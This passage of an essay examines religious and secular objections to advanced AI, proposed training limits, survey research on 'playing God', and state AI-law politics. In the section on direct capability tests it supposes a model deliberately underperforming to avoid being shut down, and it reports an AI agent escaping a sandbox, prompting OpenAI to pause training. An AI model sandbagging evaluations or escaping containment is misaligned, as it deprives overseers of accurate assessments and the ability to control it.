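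Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked for something much broader. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said "we need to draw a line in the sand" but did not say where. Britain plans to seek an international compact in 2027 that would cover human oversight and independent checks, among other things.

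| Proposal | Marker | Who would check | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until scientists and the public agree | None | Nobody named | Safety and public consent |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity, with no number yet | Nobody named | Human control |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days after training | Anthropic and its evaluators | Safety |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days after training | A government agency | Safety |
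| Bills in Congress | The regulator's assessment | A new federal regulator | Safety |
| Burnham's compact | None | Independent bodies, not yet named | Human control |

Religious leaders helped launch the call for a ban in the first row. The other proposals rest on secular arguments. Amodei, Kaplan and the bills' sponsors argue from safety. Altman and Brockman come closer to an argument from prerogative, since they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they treat that control as something people should value and keep, without saying that it comes from God.

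### Why AI has no day 14

Age is a good marker of an embryo's development because embryos develop on much the same timetable in every laboratory. Even the most skilled scientists cannot make a ten-day-old embryo as developed as a twenty-day-old one. AI engineers, by contrast, can find ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a computation threshold that marks one level of ability this year will mark a higher one next year.

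The Warnock committee could also tie its number to an event, the appearance of the primitive streak, but Pachocki's curve has no such event. Between 0.99 and 0.76 the models became able to do original mathematics, but nothing in the score showed beforehand that they would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The next dangerous ability could therefore appear at 0.74 or at 0.69.

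Direct tests of dangerous abilities would avoid that problem, but they are easier to defeat. An embryo cannot affect the record of its age, although a scientist can falsify the date it was created. A sufficiently capable model, however, might do badly on purpose if it could tell that a high score would lead its developer to shut it down.

The timing of the harm matters even more. If a laboratory keeps an embryo until day 15, inspectors can find out later and a court can punish those responsible, and nobody outside the laboratory is less safe in the meantime. But a company might discover that it cannot control an AI system only by losing control of it. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company stopped because containment had already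 failed, and with a superintelligence it might be too late to stop by then.

### The case for an arbitrary line

These difficulties make it hard to find the right number, but a limit can work without one, as the 14-day limit has. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed. A legislature could likewise forbid any training run above a certain number of operations without claiming that superintelligence begins there, as long as the number was low enough to leave a wide margin. Legislators in California and the EU have already agreed on such numbers, though only to decide who must report.

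The margin would shrink as efficiency improved, so the limit would have to fall. If efficiency doubled every year, a limit that started at 10^26 operations would have to halve every year to keep the same level of ability out of reach. After ten years it would be about 10^23, less than a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then the law would restrict universities and small firms as well as the largest companies, and inspectors could no longer rely on looking for huge data centres to find violations.

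Lifland instead favours limiting the total computing power that companies use for AI research. This would slow the search for more efficient methods, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. An inspector could check compliance by counting chips and recording what they were used for, although companies would argue about which work counted as research.

Either kind of limit would require a far greater sacrifice than the 14-day rule did in 1990, because AI companies would have to give up work they are already doing. A limit in one country would also protect less. Britain's rule protects embryos in British laboratories whatever other countries allow, but Britain could ban superintelligence and still suffer the consequences if a company elsewhere built it. Because of this kind of competition, Amodei concludes that democracies cannot safely stop. Lifland thinks the United States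 should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if that fails. For such an agreement, computing power would probably be a better marker than perplexity, because foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without trusting a score the company calculated itself.

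## How far do these objections move the public, companies and governments?

Governor Wes Moore believes that many people dislike AI because it threatens a dominion that God gave them. If he is right, people who object to playing God should be warier of AI than other people.

### Measuring aversion to playing God

The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young were the first to measure this aversion systematically, in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019). They ran seven studies on Americans recruited online. In the first, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, amounted to playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The procedures the first group thought most like playing God tended to be the ones the second group found least acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50 (0 means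 no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship).

In the second study, 365 people answered both questions about four practices, including the use in war of drones that "operate autonomously to fire missiles on enemy targets". The square of the correlation between two answers is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other.

| Practice | Correlation between "playing God" and moral acceptability | Share of variation |
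|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | −0.45 | 20% |
| Vaccinating children | −0.43 | 18% |
| Autonomous armed drones | −0.25 | 6% |
| Technologies that warm the climate | −0.17 | 3% |

Whether someone thinks armed drones play God is therefore a poor predictor of whether they accept them. Some people also think vaccines play God, and they are less willing to accept vaccination. This counts somewhat against the consistency objection, which assumes that hardly anyone would say this of a vaccine.

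Waytz and Young then wrote a questionnaire of seven statements, such as "playing God is morally wrong" and "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". People rate their agreement with each on a six-point scale. Among 304 participants, those with higher scores wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, and more to the Department of Defense, although their politics and religion partly accounted for the preference for defense. This preference is a reason to doubt that the aversion to playing God will turn people against military AI.

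Two more studies used real money, though only 30 cents a person. High scorers gave slightly less to stem-cell research. They also favoured another charity over one that promotes rice genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, even though the researchers had told them the rice was the better solution.

The scale's links with disapproval of science mostly remained after the researchers allowed for religiosity, belief in God and political ideology. This suggests that the scale measures more than piety, although four of its seven statements mention God. In the rice study, however, the link was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Where believers and unbelievers differed, believers usually judged more harshly. On the whole, the results support Moti Mizrahi's view that someone can make the charge without believing in God.

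Novelty made people more suspicious. In one study, 494 participants compared an established scientific procedure with a new one that reduced its risks. They rated the new procedure as closer to playing God and slightly less acceptable, at 5.08 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale. In the last study, one group wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, and another wrote about cooking a meal. The first group then rated the 19 procedures at about 4.05 on average, compared with 3.82 for the second.

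The softening was small. Waytz and Young excluded the many people who could not think of a time anyone had played God, which left just over 200 in each of the two groups asked to recall one, compared with 318 in the cooking group. The people left in those two groups may have been more relaxed about the idea to begin with, although Waytz and Young checked and concluded that the uneven numbers did not explain the result. The result fits Massimiliano Simons's account, in which what people count as crossing a line changes as they get used to a technology.

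None of these studies included questions about frontier AI. The participants were paid volunteers in one country, and most of the findings are correlations. The researchers acknowledge that some people may dislike a technology first and then call it playing God.

### Are religious people warier of AI?

*God or the Machine?* (2026) applied the idea to AI directly. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. A second survey asked 411 religious Americans whether they saw AI as a threat, and measured three possible links between religion and that fear: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and aversion to playing God. More religious respondents again had more negative attitudes. The paper suggests that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may help explain this. It is the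 nearest thing to a test of Moore's claim and gives the claim some support, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show that the belief caused the fear.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports two studies, with a US sample of 695, in which religious people were more open than others to asking AI for moral advice, even though the objection to delegation should be strong in that area. Barna, a Christian polling firm, found that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans, and that nearly half would trust it with their spiritual growth.

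These findings can all be true, because people often use things that worry them. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes Barna surveys of 1,514 adults and 442 Protestant pastors in late 2025. Most pastors and practising Christians worried about AI replacing God and used AI anyway. Barna ran the surveys with Gloo, which sells AI to churches and so benefits from news that Christians are adopting it.

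The objection to wrongful creation may have more support. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public who were more religious were more likely to support regulating or banning AI systems that have experiences of their own. Among AI researchers, however, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems, perhaps because they see their work as co-creation.

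Religion does not seem to be behind the recent growth in public hostility. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults that October. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Young adults, who are on average the least religious Americans, drove a rise in concern about its effects on education and the environment. The survey also suggests that familiarity has not yet softened people's views of AI, although the 2019 experiments gave some reason to expect that it would. The newest models may still seem strange to people who are used to older ones.

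*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The wish for human control resembles Moore's, but a person could hold it because of Genesis or simply because they fear an accident.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, compared support for religious and secular messages by showing almost 6,200 Americans unattributed statements by public figures. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" and to show "a genuine reverence for life". Thirty-two per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created and that developing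 it is a moral obligation.

The comparison is uneven because in his sentence Leo asks engineers to be conscientious, which hardly anyone opposes, and does not mention God, a prerogative or a limit. Respondents did not know that a pope had written it, so their agreement does not measure his influence either. Asked what they worried about for their children, 38 per cent of parents in the same survey chose the effect of AI on job prospects and 26 per cent chose the passing on of religious practice.

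### Opposition that benefits do not move

Some opponents of AI would still object to it even if it proved useful. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said they would still object if the benefits were large, that it made no difference how much AI was used in this way, and that this use would be wrong everywhere. Psychologists take such answers as signs of a moral conviction.

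The researchers later invited some participants back, after 75 days in one case and 573 in another, to do a task in which AI would help them. People with stronger moral objections used it less. Those whose objections were one standard deviation above average, or stronger than those of about five people in six, used AI 42 per cent less. This is better evidence than the survey answers, because someone who tells a pollster that no benefit could change their mind gives up nothing by saying so.

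Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The Problem with Morality*, attribute this stubbornness to what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. In one experiment they describe, a man had to choose between spending $100,000 to save one child's life and spending it on hospital improvements. He chose the child, but participants still wanted to punish him for having considered the alternative. A politician who offers voters with such values a stronger economy in return for letting machines sentence prisoners may therefore make them angrier.

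A protected value need not be religious, and a survey question about principle can easily pick up other worries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, was meant to isolate objections of principle to autonomous weapons. One of its three statements was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and another was that using such weapons is "morally unacceptable". But a person could agree with the statement about moral unacceptability because they expect the weapons to kill civilians.

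People also do not always state their motives. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that participants with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms, such as risks and costs. A senator who votes from religious conviction may likewise talk only about child safety, so official statements can understate the influence of religion.

### The fight over state AI laws

The clearest sign of religious influence in the biotechnology disputes was that a presidential commission said it began its study because of a letter from religious leaders. Officials rarely record such influence, so the best way to judge it in other cases is to look at what changed, what reasons the decision-makers gave, and whether worries about safety, jobs or children would have been enough to produce the change on their own.

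In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A week later, Common Sense Media, a secular organisation that campaigns on children and technology, called the ban "reckless" in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The faith leaders' coalition including the National Association of Evangelicals wrote to lawmakers in June, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

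The religious leaders got exactly what they asked for, but they had a lot of help. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the move to strike the provision, spoke about protecting children and performers. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, largely because they wanted to keep their states' powers. The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the provision, since even Ted Cruz, its main promoter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

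Even an organisation close to the religious campaigners argued mostly in secular terms. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* warned that the moratorium would undo state laws against pornographic deepfakes, and listed children, workers, consumers and voters among those at risk. In its poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55 per cent opposed the moratorium and 18 per cent supported it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and failed again. The institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* found 57 per cent against that attempt and 19 per cent in favour. The institute was campaigning against both measures, but Common Sense Media's poll also found opposition in both parties.

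Concerns about child protection and states' rights would probably have defeated the ban even without any letter from the churches. Religious groups may have made it easier for conservative senators to vote against their own party's leaders, but that influence is hard to measure.

### The Vatican, the bishops and the companies

AI companies and the Vatican have had easy access to each other for years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met Pope Francis in 2019, a year before the company signed the Rome Call. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to a conference on AI in Rome in June 2025, and Leo sent the participants a message. In May 2026 Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside AI models, took part in the launch of Leo's encyclical.

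It is hard to identify a product that any of these companies changed or withheld because of these objections. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms three months before the encyclical appeared. Its 14-day waiting period came six months afterwards, so the pope may have influenced it, but Dario Amodei's safety argument is enough to explain it.

The companies may have influenced the Church at least as much as the Church has influenced them. Leo gave more weight to the risk of catastrophe in September 2026 than the Vatican had in January 2025, and many of the experts whose fears he took seriously work or have worked at AI companies. A company also gains some moral credit by appearing beside a pope, even if it changes nothing.

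The US bishops set up a task force on AI after meeting technology leaders. Its members, according to Christian, include Bishop Michael Olson of Fort Worth and the theologian Charles Camosy, who both signed the December 2026 letter against legal personhood for AI. Religious conviction explains why bishops oppose AI personhood, but the task force is so far only a change within the Church. The letter appeared too late to explain why Delaware's draft bill had no sponsor by mid-November.

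### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to discuss shared principles. The resulting ten principles came out on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. The principles express the objection to delegation in secular language, since they call for humans to keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

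The King is the supreme governor of the Church of England, but the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), gives no religious reason for the principles. It refers to human dignity and to "ensuring humanity is the author of the human story". Christian writes that the principles echo Pope Leo's call to put human dignity at the centre of AI. They do resemble it, but human dignity is also in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the companies had other motives. The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) gives the aim as heading off "existential risks".

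Very little has changed so far. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the confidential discussions, says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. The principles call for "prudence at the frontier" but don't specify what a prudent company would refuse to do. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, wants engineers to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage, from a system's design to its decommissioning. An inspector could at least check whether a company had named those people.

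### Resistance in the White House

President Trump's administration kept trying to limit state regulation after Congress refused to do so. Toscano and Stone report that he signed an executive order telling two officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Early in 2026, Republican legislators in Utah were considering a bill that would make frontier AI companies publish their plans for reducing harm to children and the public. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* describes a one-sentence White House memo that called the bill "unfixable".

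If religious opinion strongly influenced the administration, that influence would likely have shown in Utah, one of the most religious states in the country, where the legislature had already banned legal personhood for AI. But the bill's supporters argued mainly about safety and children, so the memo is equally good evidence that secular arguments had failed to move the White House.

Pope Leo is also poorly placed to persuade a Republican president. PRRI (2026), an organisation that studies religion and politics, found that 56 per cent of Americans viewed Leo favourably, compared with 34 per cent for Trump. Among Republicans the figures were 47 per cent for Leo and 79 per cent for Trump, and white evangelical Protestants also preferred Trump. Leo is most popular with Democrats, whose votes Trump does not depend on.

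### Should a religious reason ground a law?

Some philosophers would object if the churches won such a fight by citing Genesis. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, argued that laws on the most basic political questions should rest on reasons that citizens of every outlook could reasonably accept, because the state forces everyone to obey them. If a legislature banned conscious machines solely because it believed that only God may create minds, an atheist engineer could go to prison for breaking a rule whose only justification she has no reason to believe. Rawls thought believers could still argue from scripture, provided that in due course they also gave reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept.

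Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, replied that this asks too much of believers, because many have no separate secular convictions about justice. Secular views about what makes a human life valuable are just as disputed, and nobody asks atheists to find a religious argument for theirs. Martin Luther King appealed to God's law when he opposed segregation, and few people now wish he had left it out. Rawls answered that King's cause had ample support in public reasons such as equal citizenship.

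Jürgen Habermas, who opposed genetic design on secular grounds, argues that citizens may use religious arguments, but legislators and judges have to justify laws in language that everyone can understand. He thinks unbelievers should help translate religious arguments into such language. His example is the belief that God made human beings in his image, which philosophers turned into the idea that all people have equal dignity.

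In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's laws against Sunday trading. The laws were originally meant to make people keep the Sabbath, but the court held that they now served the secular purpose of giving everyone the same day of rest. By that reasoning, a legislature could require a human to decide prison sentences even if most of its members were motivated by Genesis, because accountability to fellow citizens is a sufficient public reason for the rule.

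A permanent ban on artificial minds would be harder to defend in this way. Its supporters could argue that such minds might suffer, but that would justify the ban only while the danger lasted. Wolterstorff would let a majority pass the law for its religious reason anyway, as long as it respected everyone's constitutional rights. Many Americans might be uneasy about that. *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life* (Rotolo and Smith, 2026) found that most Americans want churches to stay out of politics, although a churchgoer voting according to her faith is different from a church campaigning.
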